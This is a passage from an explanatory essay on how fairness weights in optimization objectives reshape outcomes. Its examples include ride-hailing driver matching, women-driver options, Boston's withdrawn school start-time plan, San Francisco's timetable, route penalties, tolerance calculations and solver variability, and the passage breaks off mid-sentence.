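The scores are equal at *w* = 0.25. The term has no effect until *w* passes this breakpoint, when both rides swap. B's fare then rises from 8 to 20, and A's falls from 20 to 8. Rider 1 waits 4 minutes instead of 2, and rider 2 waits 4 instead of 3. Total waiting time rises by 60 percent, but total fares stay at 28, so a company that tracked only revenue would see no change.

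The breakpoint is the extra waiting time divided by the extra fare for B, or 3/12. If rider 1 paid only 10, the breakpoint would be 3/2, six times as high. The same weight therefore rearranges more rides when fares differ widely.

Even when the swap happens, it may not make pay more equal. If B started the round 10 behind A, the swap puts B 2 ahead. If B started 5 behind, the swap puts B 7 ahead, which widens the gap. A term that rewards every unit of fare for the lower earner, however small the gap, can overshoot. The next round would then favour A.

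### How one match changes the next

The swap also changes where each driver ends up. Suppose rider 1 is going to a quiet suburb, where the driver will find no more fares that evening, and rider 2 is making a short trip within the centre, where the driver will find three more fares of 8. Without the fairness term, B takes rider 2 and earns 8 + 24 = 32, while A takes rider 1 and earns 20. With the term, B earns 20 and A earns 32. The term therefore raises B's first fare by 12 but lowers B's total for the evening by 12.

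DiDi's future-value term is meant to account for this. It would give the trip to the suburb a lower weight. A fairness term could use the same estimates to compare drivers' expected earnings over the evening rather than the fares currently on offer.

Location also matters because giving a driver priority only gets them the best of the nearby trips. Makhdomi and Gillani (2024), in *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing*, point out that low earners in low-demand areas may keep getting only the best routes those areas offer. Their system therefore also moves these drivers to places with higher predicted demand.

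A fairness term could change the future values, because DiDi's program updates them every ten seconds from the matches it has just made. If a fairness term gave better trips to drivers in a poor district, the program's estimate of what drivers earn there would rise. The program would then raise the weight of every trip that ends in that district, including trips by drivers the term was not meant to help.

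### Nearest driver or poorest driver

Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, simulated a 40-hour week in a city with a square street grid. All drivers worked the same hours at the same speed, so differences in pay came only from chance, location and the matching rule. Each request went to the nearest free car within one kilometre, and riders gave up after five minutes.

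The study measured inequality in drivers' pay with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. Countries usually score between 0.2 and 0.4. At the lowest demand, the drivers' coefficient was 0.18 with 5 cars per square kilometre and 0.45 with 25. Once riders wanted 60 percent of the distance the cars could cover, it fell to about 0.01 at every density reported. In a city where trips start and end in the same areas, the nearest-driver rule produced very unequal pay only when there were too many cars for the riders.

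But when most trips ran outward from the centre, as they do in the evening, the coefficient was still 0.38 at the same 60 percent level of demand. The rule kept choosing cars near the centre, and those cars ended up on the outskirts, where few new riders were close enough for the drivers to get another trip.

Bokányi and Hannák then changed the rule so that each request went to whichever free driver within a kilometre had earned the least so far. Incomes became more equal in all five city layouts they tested. In the outward-flow city, average income also rose, because the lowest earners were often stranded on the outskirts and giving them trips brought their cars back into use. The study plots these gains but doesn't give exact figures.

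When idle drivers in the outward-flow city headed back to the centre instead of waiting where they were, average income rose by almost 200 percent and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The starting value of 0.22 is hard to reconcile with the same study's values of 0.38 and above for this layout, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The direction still makes sense, and it suggests that part of the inequality came from where cars waited rather than from who had priority.

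Bokányi and Hannák conclude that small changes to such a system can cause large differences in income. But their test of the poorest-driver rule doesn't show this for small weights, because the rule gives strict priority to the lowest earner within a kilometre. They did not raise a weight gradually to see when the outcome changed. Their simulated dispatcher also handles requests one at a time, oldest first, and leaves out surge pricing, so the numbers may not apply to a real platform. They acknowledge that the differences in their model would even out over a long enough period, but a driver with weekly bills may not be able to wait that long.

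### Shared rides in New York

Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, used real demand. They simulated cars with room for four passengers and took their requests from New York taxi records for spring 2016. Their program matched once a minute and used a neural network to estimate future value. They compared four objectives:

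- the number of requests served
- total driver income
- total driver income, minus a penalty for differences between neighbourhoods in the share of requests served
- total driver income, minus a penalty for differences between drivers' incomes.

*HCRide* (2025) reports large differences in average waiting time across 491 regions of Shenzhen, and between times of day within regions, based on over a million orders.

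With 50 drivers, the penalty on pay differences served the largest share of requests, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood, even though it wasn't designed to help riders. Raman and colleagues suggest that it steered drivers towards short, cheap trips, which left time for more of them. With 200 drivers, there were too few short trips for everyone, and maximizing the number of requests served did best on both measures.

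Serving the worst-off neighbourhood went together with serving more riders overall, but with 200 drivers, the penalty narrowed the spread of income by lowering earnings across the board. No objective raised the lowest earners' pay above what they got when the program just maximized requests.

A penalty on differences can easily have this effect. Suppose one plan pays two drivers 100 and 60, and another pays them 60 each. The first has a total of 160 and a variance of 400, while the second has a total of 120 and a variance of 0. If the program subtracts λ times the variance from the total, it selects the second plan when λ exceeds 0.1. One driver loses 40 and the other gains nothing. An objective that gave extra weight to the lower income would not lead to this choice, because the lower income is 60 in both plans.

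This study uses real requests, so it is stronger evidence about demand than the grid simulation, but it tested each objective on a single day. Raman and colleagues also tried seven strengths of the pay penalty but only one version of the request-maximizing objective, which gave the penalty more chances to perform best with 50 drivers.

### Moving money instead of cars

Raman and colleagues propose leaving the matching unchanged and redistributing income afterwards. Each driver keeps a fraction *r* of their fares for the day and pays the rest into a pool. Drivers then receive money from the pool in proportion to how far the amount they kept falls short of their contribution to the total.

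They measure this contribution by the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. If the drivers joined the city one at a time, each would raise total income by some amount. A driver's Shapley value is the average of this increase over every possible order of joining.

In an example from the same paper, one rider will pay 10 and another will pay 5. Drivers 1 and 2 can reach the first rider, and drivers 2 and 3 can reach the second. Driver 1 adds 10 to the total fares when first in the order, but 0 when last, because the other two can already serve both riders. The average over all six orders is 5.83. (The paper gives 5, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) In one possible assignment, driver 1 takes the fare of 10, driver 2 takes the fare of 5, and driver 3 gets nothing.

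| Driver | Fares | Shapley value | Pay if *r* = 0.5 | Pay if *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.83 | 5.83 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.83 | 5.83 | 4.93 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.07 |

With *r* = 0.5, every driver ends up with their Shapley value. This happens whenever no driver keeps more than that value at the start, because the shortfalls then add up to exactly the amount in the pool. With *r* = 0.9, driver 1 keeps more than 5.83, so the pool is too small to cover the other drivers' shortfalls.

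In the New York simulations, most drivers ended up close to their Shapley values for *r* between 0.5 and 0.9. Drivers still gained by contributing more. At *r* = 0.9, a driver whose contribution doubled could expect about 80 percent more pay. The scheme also guarantees each driver at least their Shapley value multiplied by *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is smaller.

If drivers behave as before, redistribution doesn't change which driver gets which trip or make any rider wait longer, which no weight in the matching can guarantee. But the simulation assumes that drivers behave as before. Real drivers might turn down more trips if they kept only part of the fare, or move to a rival company. They would also have to trust a calculation that depends on what would have happened without them, which the company can only estimate.

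### A class project and a theorem

In *Uber Stable*, Acharya, Chen and Xiao (2024) found that a term meant to equalize pay raised total revenue but slightly widened the spread of incomes. The term moved low-earning drivers up the riders' rankings in a deferred acceptance algorithm where drivers proposed to riders. The evidence is thin because the study was an undergraduate class project with 15 drivers, 15 riders and 50 rounds.

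The result is possible because deferred acceptance doesn't guarantee that a priority will help the people who receive it, but it may also be noise. Total income ranged from about 13,500 to 18,100 across nine listed results for deferred acceptance, a far larger variation than the slight difference in spread. Acharya and colleagues also measured spread by the standard deviation, which would rise by 10 percent if every driver's income rose by 10 percent, even though each driver's share of the total would stay the same.

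Xu and Xu (2020), in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare*, study unequal pay caused by rider discrimination, which the simulations of identical drivers leave out. Riders can see a driver's name and photograph after the match and may cancel because of the driver's race, gender or age. A company that wants to avoid cancellations will send more trips to the drivers whom riders favour, and the others will earn less.

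In their model, the program must deal with each request as it arrives. They define fairness as the average number of completed matches per driver in the worst-off group, and compare each method's profit and fairness with upper limits on what perfect foresight could achieve. They prove that no method can guarantee shares of the two limits that add up to more than 100 percent. For example, none can guarantee both 60 percent of the profit limit and 50 percent of the fairness limit. Their own method switches at random between a plan for profit and a plan for fairness, and an even split guarantees about 23 percent of each limit. These are worst-case results, as in the theory of kidney exchange, and a real city may allow much more of both profit and fairness.

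### Women riders and women drivers

No ride-hailing company appears to have published an evaluation of how a fairness weight in live use affects waiting times, individual drivers' earnings and the spread of pay. The nearest public example is the option for women to ride with women drivers. Its purpose is safety rather than equal pay, but like a fairness weight, it favours some pairings over others.

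Lyft launched its version, Women+ Connect, in September 2023 in cities with relatively many women drivers for each woman rider (Los Angeles Times, *Lyft to match women riders to women drivers in safety feature*, 2023). It launched the option nationwide in February 2024, and by early March the option had accounted for more than 10 million rides, as Conlisk (2024) reported for the company in *We can just talk about anything*. Uber brought a similar option to American riders in July 2025 (WCCF Radio, *Uber Letting Riders Request Women Drivers*, 2025) and extended its Brazilian version to the whole country in June 2026 (Salvatico, *Como funciona o Uber Mulher?*, 2026). MobileSyrup's *Uber Canada adds women driver preference, other safety features* (2026) announced a Canadian version in November.

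The main published result comes from Lyft itself, which reported that riders who opted in had about 60 percent more rides with women or nonbinary drivers in the first six weeks. The company gave no figures for waiting times or earnings. The increase may include extra trips by riders who felt safer, so it doesn't measure how much the matching changed. Lyft also quoted drivers who said they now worked more at night, but it chose whom to quote, and those drivers may not be typical.

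The number of women drivers limits how many women riders the option can match with a woman driver. In a radio report, Dahlstrom-Eckman (2023) gave Lyft's estimate that women were about half of its riders but only 23 percent of its drivers. Suppose women drive 23 percent of trips and every woman rider opts in. Women drivers could then cover at most 46 percent of women's rides, twice the share under random matching, and only if they never carried men. The limit rises only if the option persuades more women to drive or to work longer hours.

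Scarcity also makes riders wait longer. If idle drivers are at random locations, the average distance to the nearest one is proportional to the inverse square root of their density. A rider who accepted only women drivers would be about 1/√0.23, or 2.1, times as far from the nearest one as from the nearest driver of any gender. *Uber Mulher amplia alcance, mas mulheres são menos de 11% dos motoristas* (Camossa, 2026) reports that women make up less than 11 percent of drivers in Brazil, which would make the factor there at least 3.

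*Economics of Women-Driver Ride Hailing*, in UCLA Anderson Review, summarizes a 2018 game-theory model by Pengfei Guo, Christopher Tang and others. The model also predicts longer waits if a company pairs women only with women and men only with men. In the model, the company has to pay women drivers more to recruit them and charge women riders less to make up for the wait, but it can still profit if enough new women riders join.

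A preference for women drivers affects waits less than a strict rule does, because the program can still send a man when no woman driver is close enough. The weight the company gives the preference determines what counts as close enough, and neither Uber nor Lyft appears to have published that weight.

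## What happened when equity entered school timetables and road routes?

A school bus, like a ride-hailing car, has to start each job where it finished the last one. It takes pupils to one school, then goes out again for a second and often a third. This lets a district run far fewer buses, but only if its schools start at different times.

### One bus, three schools

Suppose a district has a high school that starts at 7:30 and two elementary schools, Elm and Oak, that start at 8:30 and 9:30. Each school needs 20 buses, and the same 20 serve all three. If the high school moves to 8:30 and nothing else changes, the district needs 40 buses at that hour. To manage with 20, it has to give the 7:30 start to Elm or Oak. Starting teenagers later therefore means either starting younger children earlier or paying for more buses.

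That bill matters most in cities like Boston, which spends as much as $5,000 a year on each pupil it transports, compared with a national average of about $1,000, according to Bertsimas and Delarue's *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, reports in *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* that changing one Boston school's start time in 2016 unexpectedly raised costs by more than $1 million. The city later valued a saving of 50 buses at about $5 million a year, or $100,000 each, so changing that one school's start time cost as much as ten extra buses.

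### Better routes with the old start times

In April 2017 Boston Public Schools invited outsiders to design better bus routes. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won, and *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the team's method. The program first assigns pupils to stops within walking distance, and it can rule out stops that would make a child cross a major road or an unsafe area. It then links the stops into trips. For each school it prepares several alternative sets of trips, some with few buses and long rides, others with more buses and shorter rides. Next it chooses one set for each school, considering all the schools together, so that as many buses as possible can go on to another school. Finally, it gives each bus its schedule for the day.

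In simulated districts, giving each school two possible sets of trips instead of one, and choosing the sets for all schools jointly, cut the number of buses by 20 percent. The cheapest routes for one school may be so long that its buses finish too late to serve another school.

With the existing start times, the program needed 530 buses in Boston, compared with 650 for the routes staff had drawn by hand. The district cautiously removed only 50 in the first year. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Buses drove a million fewer miles that year, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), and a district official said that younger pupils and those in dangerous neighbourhoods now had shorter walks to their stops. The published accounts don't give the number of pupils whose stop or bus changed.

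### Turning a timetable into an objective

The team then extended the model to choose start times. If *t*_S is the start time of school S, the program minimizes

Σ *a*(S, *t*_S) + Σ *b*(S, *t*_S, S′, *t*_S′),

where the first sum runs over schools and the second over pairs of schools. The cost *a* measures how bad a time is for one school, such as 7:30 for a high school. The cost *b* measures how badly two schools' times fit together. Each is a weighted sum of the district's aims, with weights that policymakers choose.

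The term *b* accounts for bus costs. Two trips score −1 if a bus can go from one to the other without waiting, and the score rises to 0 as the wait grows to a set limit. The sum of these scores roughly estimates how many buses a timetable will need. The program uses this estimate because working out full bus routes for every possible timetable would take far too long.

The model can also express equity as the squared difference between two groups' average dissatisfaction with their start times. Squaring multiplies one school's dissatisfaction by another's, so the best time for each school depends on the times of the others, even if they share no buses. Like the penalty on differences in drivers' pay, this equity term can shrink a gap by making the better-off group worse off.

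Even small versions of this problem can be too hard to solve exactly, so the program uses local search. It starts from a timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the other schools' times fixed, and repeats this until nothing improves. In tests on simulated districts, changing one school at a time came close to the best known results, as long as the researchers ran the search from several random starting timetables and kept the best result. A search that changes one school at a time can stop at a timetable that changing two schools together might still improve.

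Only exact optimizers guarantee that a favoured quantity never falls as its weight rises, so anyone who edits the weights in this method can't rely on that guarantee. And because the search starts from random timetables, nothing keeps the result close to the existing timetable unless the objective penalizes change. The model lets the district do this by adding a penalty to *a* whenever a school's new time differs from its current one.

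### Sixteen days in December

Under a 1990 policy, Boston divided its schools among 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 starts and promised to rotate the times every five years, but it never did. By 2017, 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, although medical research supports later starts for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00, and some walked home in the dark. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later.

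The district surveyed parents and staff. They mostly preferred starts between 8:00 and 8:30 but disagreed widely, even within a single school. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses. The district therefore pursued broader aims. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to share the benefits fairly.

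On 6 December 2017 the School Committee, which had dropped the walk-zone priority four years earlier, unanimously approved a policy based on these aims. The district published each school's new start time the following night.

The plan was much better than the old schedule by the district's own measures. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33 to 15 percent. About 54 percent of pupils in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Under the old times, the highest share for any of these groups was 39 percent, among white pupils. The district and the researchers also expected to save a further $12 million a year, according to their *Bus Routing Optimization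 Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*.

But the plan changed the start times of about 85 percent of the schools, with a median change of one hour. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that seventeen schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. Some would move from 9:30 to 7:15. The Boston Teachers Union said that nearly half of all elementary pupils would start at 7:30 or earlier. At the Mendell Elementary School, the day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10, so working parents would need to arrange more than two extra hours of childcare.

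The Henderson School taught pupils with serious medical needs alongside other children, from kindergarten to grade 12. The district had promised to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, and it wanted high schools to start later, yet its plan moved the Henderson's start from 8:30 to 7:15. Nobody has published an explanation, but a weighted objective easily allows this. Bertsimas and colleagues gave priority to special education by optimizing the total preference score of all schools with many special education students, and that total can rise while one school's score falls. To guarantee that the Henderson would not start so early, the district would have needed a hard constraint.

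Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Michelle Wu, the city council president, said no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next. On 22 December, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times, writing that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (*Read Boston superintendent’s letter on decision not to implement the new school* (2017)). The district kept the new bus routes.

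### Was the algorithm to blame?

Protesters carried signs that read "Families over algorithms". One response is that they were blaming a computer for a political choice. Officials had chosen the aims and weights, and the program found a timetable to fit them. Sébastien Martin, who helped design the program, told Education Week (2019) that "the algorithm is not able to make a political decision" and could only show trade-offs.

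Joi Ito, then at the MIT Media Lab, first took this view himself. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls co-signing a newspaper article that urged readers to criticize the city's political process and not the algorithm. After meeting the designers, he came to think the plan was better than the old timetable for most people. The designers showed him a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, though white families made up only about 15 percent of the school system. Ito now thought most people would have supported the plan if they had understood its purpose.

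The other reading is that the consultation was at fault. The district held 17 community meetings and heard from about 10,000 people, but the law professor Ellen Goodman argues in The Regulatory Review that it never made clear how start times would shift or let families try out the model. Parents could support later high school start times without knowing that their own six-year-old would start at 7:15. The order of events supports Goodman's argument, since the committee voted on the aims a day before families saw the times.

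Both readings can be true, but neither fully explains the opposition. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, also opposed the plan, so the protest didn't come only from privileged families defending good start times. The district's analysis had found that the changes did not disproportionately affect any racial or income group. The NAACP and its allies replied that parents in low-wage jobs have less freedom to rearrange their hours and less money for after-school care. So even when good start times are shared equally, changing the schedule can burden some families more than others, and none of the district's stated aims measured that burden.

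Parents elsewhere have objected to the same trade-off. In Saint Paul, Minnesota, the school board postponed its changes several times because of the negative reaction to proposed earlier start times for elementary schools, according to Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later*.

### Three causes of the upheaval

Boston replaced a timetable that had been mostly unchanged since 1990 and adopted several ambitious aims at once, rather than adding a small weight to an existing objective. Its experience is therefore not evidence that small edits to an objective have large effects.

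Many schools had to change their times, some because the new aims required it and others because they shared buses with those schools. The program may also have changed some schools' times unnecessarily because the objective put too little weight on keeping them as they were.

We can use the three-school district to tell these causes apart. Suppose its only new aim is to start the high school after 8:00 while still using 20 buses. Four timetables do this.

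| High school (now 7:30) | Elm (now 8:30) | Oak (now 9:30) | Schools moved | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 2 | 2 hours |
| 8:30 | 9:30 | 7:30 | 3 | 4 hours |
| 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 2 | 4 hours |
| 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | 3 | 4 hours |

Meeting the aim requires moving the high school, and because the schools share buses, at least one elementary school must move too. The top row does this with two hours of change, and any more is unnecessary. If the objective puts no value on keeping existing times, all four timetables tie and the program may return any of them. Even a tiny penalty on change would make it return the top row.

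Boston's other main aim was that elementary pupils should not finish late. If this rules out 9:30 for Elm and Oak, only the bottom two rows remain. Both involve four hours of change, which the first aim alone did not require.

Wu proposed a limit of one hour per year, which would rule out switching to either remaining timetable all at once but would let the district reach the bottom row in two steps. The high school and Elm would swap times in the first year, and the high school and Oak would swap in the second. Neither swap would require another bus.

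To separate the causes in Boston, someone would have to rerun the model with each aim removed in turn, then with a rising penalty on change, and count the schools that moved each time. Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district, but the published accounts don't include this comparison. Those accounts show that the first two causes were at work, but not how much each contributed.

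The aims required a lot of change, because a district can't cut the share of high school students who start before 8:00 from 74 to 6 percent without retiming the schools that most of them attend. The million-dollar surprise of 2016 shows that the shared buses mattered too. Chang went further and told a public meeting that no meaningful change was possible without affecting most schools (GBH, 2017). That may be true, but no published run of the model tests it.

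The evidence on the third cause is less direct. The district did not list keeping existing times among its aims, although the model could have included it. Ito writes that the researchers could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases, such as schools that finished at 1:30. This suggests that at least some of the worst changes were avoidable, though nobody has reported how avoiding them would have affected the number of buses or the fairness of the schedule. Goodman expects that a more stable plan would have been less equitable.

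Cost-cutting alone might also have changed many schools' start times. Bertsimas and colleagues found a timetable that needed 450 buses, 15 percent fewer than the best routes they could find with the old start times.

### San Francisco moved every school

In 2021 San Francisco changed the start times of all 133 of its schools, a larger share than in Boston, and kept the changes. Delarue and Martin also worked on this project, with Zhen Lian. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* puts the savings at more than $5 million a year.

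This time the researchers generated a few thousand good timetables instead of looking for a single best one. They used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. Officials then ticked boxes in a spreadsheet to set their requirements and see which options remained. Delarue told UVA Darden, his business school, that letting people who know the schools explore what is possible mattered more than the optimization itself.

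San Francisco changed start times at nearly every school without provoking a revolt, which suggests that the number of schools moved can't by itself explain what happened in Boston. But the comparison doesn't prove that the spreadsheet made the difference. A new state law required later starts for older pupils, and classes had been online during the pandemic, so families were already rebuilding their routines. Some changes may also have been small. The city went from as many as 18 start times to three, and a school that moved from 8:30 to 8:40 would count as changed just like one that moved by two hours.

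In a 2022 survey, parents rated the new times 3.26 out of 5 on average, slightly above the neutral score of 3, according to a student research poster, *Surprise?* (2023). Asian families averaged 3.41 and African American families 2.98.

A more recent experiment supports the idea that people need to see a proposal before they can say what they want. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) used a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times, and made stability an explicit objective. Language models, each with hidden preferences, played parents, principals and officials who discussed timetables with an AI assistant connected to an optimizer. The assistant found the best timetable for its user 65 percent of the time after a conversation, but only 17 percent of the time after a single exchange, even when the user tried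 to explain everything in it. However, simulated parents are easier to satisfy than real ones, and each conversation served only one person, whereas Boston had to find one timetable for thousands of families who disagreed.

### When drivers share the road

A navigation app can also include values in its objective, for example by penalizing roads that pass schools or favoring scenic ones. The effects differ from those in the school timetable because no program chooses all the routes together. Each driver takes the route that looks best for them, and the resulting traffic changes travel times for everyone else.

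Suppose 900 drivers an hour can take either a main road past a school or a residential street. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars an hour, and the street takes 16 minutes plus two minutes for every 100 cars. Drivers settle at 800 on the main road and 100 on the street, where both routes take 18 minutes, so nobody gains by switching.

Now every driver's app adds a few minutes to its estimate for the main road, to keep cars away from the school. Drivers switch to the other route until the two look equally fast again.

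| Penalty on the main road | Cars on main road | Cars on street | Total driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 100 | 270 hours |
| 3 minutes | 700 | 200 | 265 hours |
| 6 minutes | 600 | 300 | 270 hours |

The smaller penalty doubles the traffic on the street but reduces total driving time. This is possible because nobody was minimizing the total. Drivers chose routes for themselves and had no reason to consider that leaving the main road would make it faster for everyone still on it. If an exact optimizer had already been minimizing total driving time, an added weight couldn't have reduced it further.

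With the larger penalty, total driving time is back where it started, while the street has three times its original traffic.

Congestion also prevents the sudden jumps at a breakpoint. Each extra minute of penalty moves about 33 drivers, because the street gets slower as they arrive. If the app treated both routes as fixed at 18 minutes, the slightest penalty would send all 900 drivers down the street, and their trips would take 34 minutes.

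The effect also depends on how many drivers use the app. If only 100 of the 900 do, a 3-minute penalty sends all of them down the street, but other drivers take their place on the main road. Traffic on both roads stays the same, so the school gets no relief. With 150 users, the street carries 150 cars. With 200 or more, it carries 200, because the street is then slow enough that any further users stay on the main road despite the penalty.

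## Can the rearrangement be predicted or limited?

Anyone who can run an exact optimizer can find out, before adopting a weight, how large it must be to change the plan and whom it would reassign. This takes two runs for a bonus on a single edge, but can take far more for a policy that changes many edges by different amounts. Limiting the rearrangement is harder, and usually means either a worse result on the original objective or less help for the people the weight is meant to benefit.

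### The tolerance of an edge

An edge's tolerance is the amount by which its weight can change before the best solution changes. Finding it means solving the problem twice, first as usual and then with the edge forced out (if the best solution uses it) or forced in (if it doesn't). The tolerance is the difference between the two totals.

In the ring of five drivers, the best plan is worth 50.1. The best plan that includes D3–R4, the pairing that gives the wheelchair user a car with a ramp, is "all shift", worth 50.0. The tolerance is therefore 0.1, the breakpoint found earlier. Excluding a pairing that the current plan uses, such as D2–R2, also makes "all shift" the best option, so the weight of D2–R2 could fall by 0.1 before the program dropped it. All ten pairings in the ring have the same tolerance because the current plan has only one serious alternative.

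The method works because a bonus on one edge raises the value of every plan that contains the edge by the same amount and leaves all other plans unchanged. The ranking among plans with the edge stays the same, as does the ranking among plans without it, so only the best plan in each group matters. Jäger and Panasenko (2026), in *Algorithms for Computing Set Tolerances*, state the formulas for any problem that minimizes a sum of costs, including shortest routes and tours. They also give a simple way to force an edge in or out without special software, by making its cost extremely low or high, solving the problem, and restoring the original cost before adding up the total.

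The second run also produces the plan that would replace the old one, so the company can count the people who would be reassigned. Ties aside, the program keeps the old plan if the bonus on one edge is below the tolerance, and returns the plan from the second run if the bonus is above it, however large.

Testing edges one at a time can give false reassurance, though. Suppose the company puts a bonus of 0.06 on each of two edges, D3–R4 and D4–R5. Each bonus is below the tolerance of 0.1 and would change nothing by itself. Together they raise "all shift" to 50.12, and all five drivers move.

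Jäger and Panasenko calculate tolerances for a whole set of edges with a linear program that has one constraint for every subset of the set. Each constraint requires solving the original problem with that subset forced in and the rest of the set forced out. A set of 20 edited edges has more than a million subsets.

Even then, one number can't describe the result. Suppose the company runs two separate rings and can lower the weight of one current pairing in each. Taking 0.1 off each pairing, a total of 0.2, changes neither ring, but taking 0.11 off only one pairing rearranges its ring. *Extending the definition of set tolerances* (2024) distinguishes the regular tolerance, here 0.2, from the reverse tolerance, here 0.1. A policymaker who wants a guarantee that holds however the changes are divided needs the reverse tolerance.

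### Sweeping one weight

Most policies give the same bonus to every member of a group, so only one number varies. A sweep over that number can find every breakpoint without trying every value. Suppose a kidney exchange has three plans worth considering, and *b* is the bonus for each sensitized patient.

| Plan | Transplants | Of these, to sensitized patients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 10 + 2*b* |
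| B | 9 | 4 | 9 + 4*b* |
| C | 7 | 5 | 7 + 5*b* |

The exchange doesn't know this table in advance. It runs the program with no bonus and gets A, then with *b* = 5, the largest bonus it would consider, and gets C. A and C both score 12 at *b* = 1, so it runs the program there and gets B, which scores 13.

The exchange now repeats the step on each side of B. A and B both score 11 at *b* = 0.5, and a run there finds nothing better, so 0.5 is a breakpoint. B and C both score 17 at *b* = 2, and a run there finds nothing better either, so 2 is the other breakpoint. The exchange has found all three plans and both breakpoints in five runs. No other plan can score higher between the tested values, because each plan's score is a straight line, and a line that is on or below the best plan's line at both ends of an interval can't rise above it in the middle.

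Finding *n* breakpoints this way takes about 2*n* + 1 runs. Dickerson and colleagues instead raised the bonus from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.05, which takes 201 runs for each pool and locates a breakpoint only to within one step.

The method becomes impractical when there are too many breakpoints, which can happen when the bonuses are unequal. If ten edges share the same bonus, there are at most ten breakpoints. If their bonuses are in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of the edges has a different total bonus, so there could be as many as 1,023 breakpoints, though most problems will have fewer.

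Varying several weights at once is harder still, because trying ten values for each of six weights takes a million runs. A school district with many aims can therefore only sample the possibilities. A sweep also describes only a single round of matching. If today's matches affect who is waiting tomorrow, the exchange has to simulate months of rounds at each weight, and the guarantee that a replaced plan never returns no longer applies to the monthly totals.

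### Separating the edit from the noise

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because solvers don't always return the same plan for the same problem. In the three-pair kidney pool, L can swap with K or with M. Suppose the solver picks each swap half the time, and the exchange then adds a small bonus for M. If the exchange compares one run before the edit with one run after, it has an even chance of finding no change and an even chance of finding that all three pairs changed. The edit actually raises M's chance of a transplant from one half to certainty, which neither result shows.

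The remedy is to run both the unchanged and the edited problem many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a solver's arbitrary choices. The exchange can then compare how often each patient receives a kidney in the two sets of runs. If two runs of the unchanged problem differ on 30 of 200 pairs, a difference of 30 pairs after the edit is no evidence that the edit had an effect. Using the same seed for both versions isn't enough, because a tiny change in a weight can also change the course of the solver's search.

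In *When Solvers Get Moody*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) tried to solve each of 1,009 integer programs from a standard library 100 times, changing only the seed and the order of the variables and constraints. Many problems behaved much the same every time, but some varied enormously. On one problem, most runs finished in well under a minute, while 11 were still unfinished after four hours. Another problem had never been solved to proven optimality, but two of the 100 runs did so, one in about two minutes and the other in nearly three hours.

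The study measured running time, effort and the remaining gap to the best possible total. It did not compare the solutions themselves, so its results don't show how many assignments would differ from run to run. But running time affects assignments whenever there is a deadline, because a dispatcher that has to answer within two seconds uses whatever plan the solver has found by then.

Adegbindin and colleagues trained a model to predict variability, and it predicted more variability for problems whose objectives repeat the same numbers. They suggest that repeated numbers create ties, which give the solver more chances to diverge. An exchange that counts every transplant as 1 is an extreme case of such repetition. Problem size did not explain which problems were erratic.

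*Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) describes another way ties matter. A solver usually begins with an easier version of the problem that allows fractions. This version can have several tied optimal bases, which are different internal descriptions of an optimum. They all give the same limit on the best total, but the later search depends on which one the solver happens to reach.

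The noise also depends on the software. Adegbindin and colleagues ran 388 problems with two solvers, and the rank correlation between the solvers' variability scores was only 0.40. An exchange that switches solvers should therefore measure the noise again.

### Algorithms that change gradually

An exact optimizer's solution has to change abruptly at a breakpoint. Some researchers have instead designed algorithms that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that changing the weights by a total of *d* changes the output by at most *L* × *d*, where *L* is a constant. For matchings, Kumabe and Yoshida measure the change in output as the total weight of the pairings that enter or leave the matching, plus any changes in the weights of pairings that stay.

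The exact program for the ring fails this test badly. When the bonus goes from 0.0999 to 0.1001, five pairings leave and five enter, with a total weight of about 100. That is 500,000 times the change in the bonus, and the ratio has no upper limit because the two bonuses can be arbitrarily close to the breakpoint.

No sensible algorithm can meet the definition without using randomness. Kumabe and Yoshida's proof uses two roads between the same points, the first with weight 0 and the second with weight 1. If the two weights are swapped gradually over a thousand steps, an algorithm without randomness has to choose the first road at the start and the second at the end, so its whole route must switch at one of those small steps. A randomized algorithm can avoid this by choosing the second road with slightly higher probability at each step. The definition therefore compares the probabilities of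 the possible routes under the old and new weights, pairing old routes with new ones so that the average difference is as small as possible.

For matching, their algorithm works as follows:

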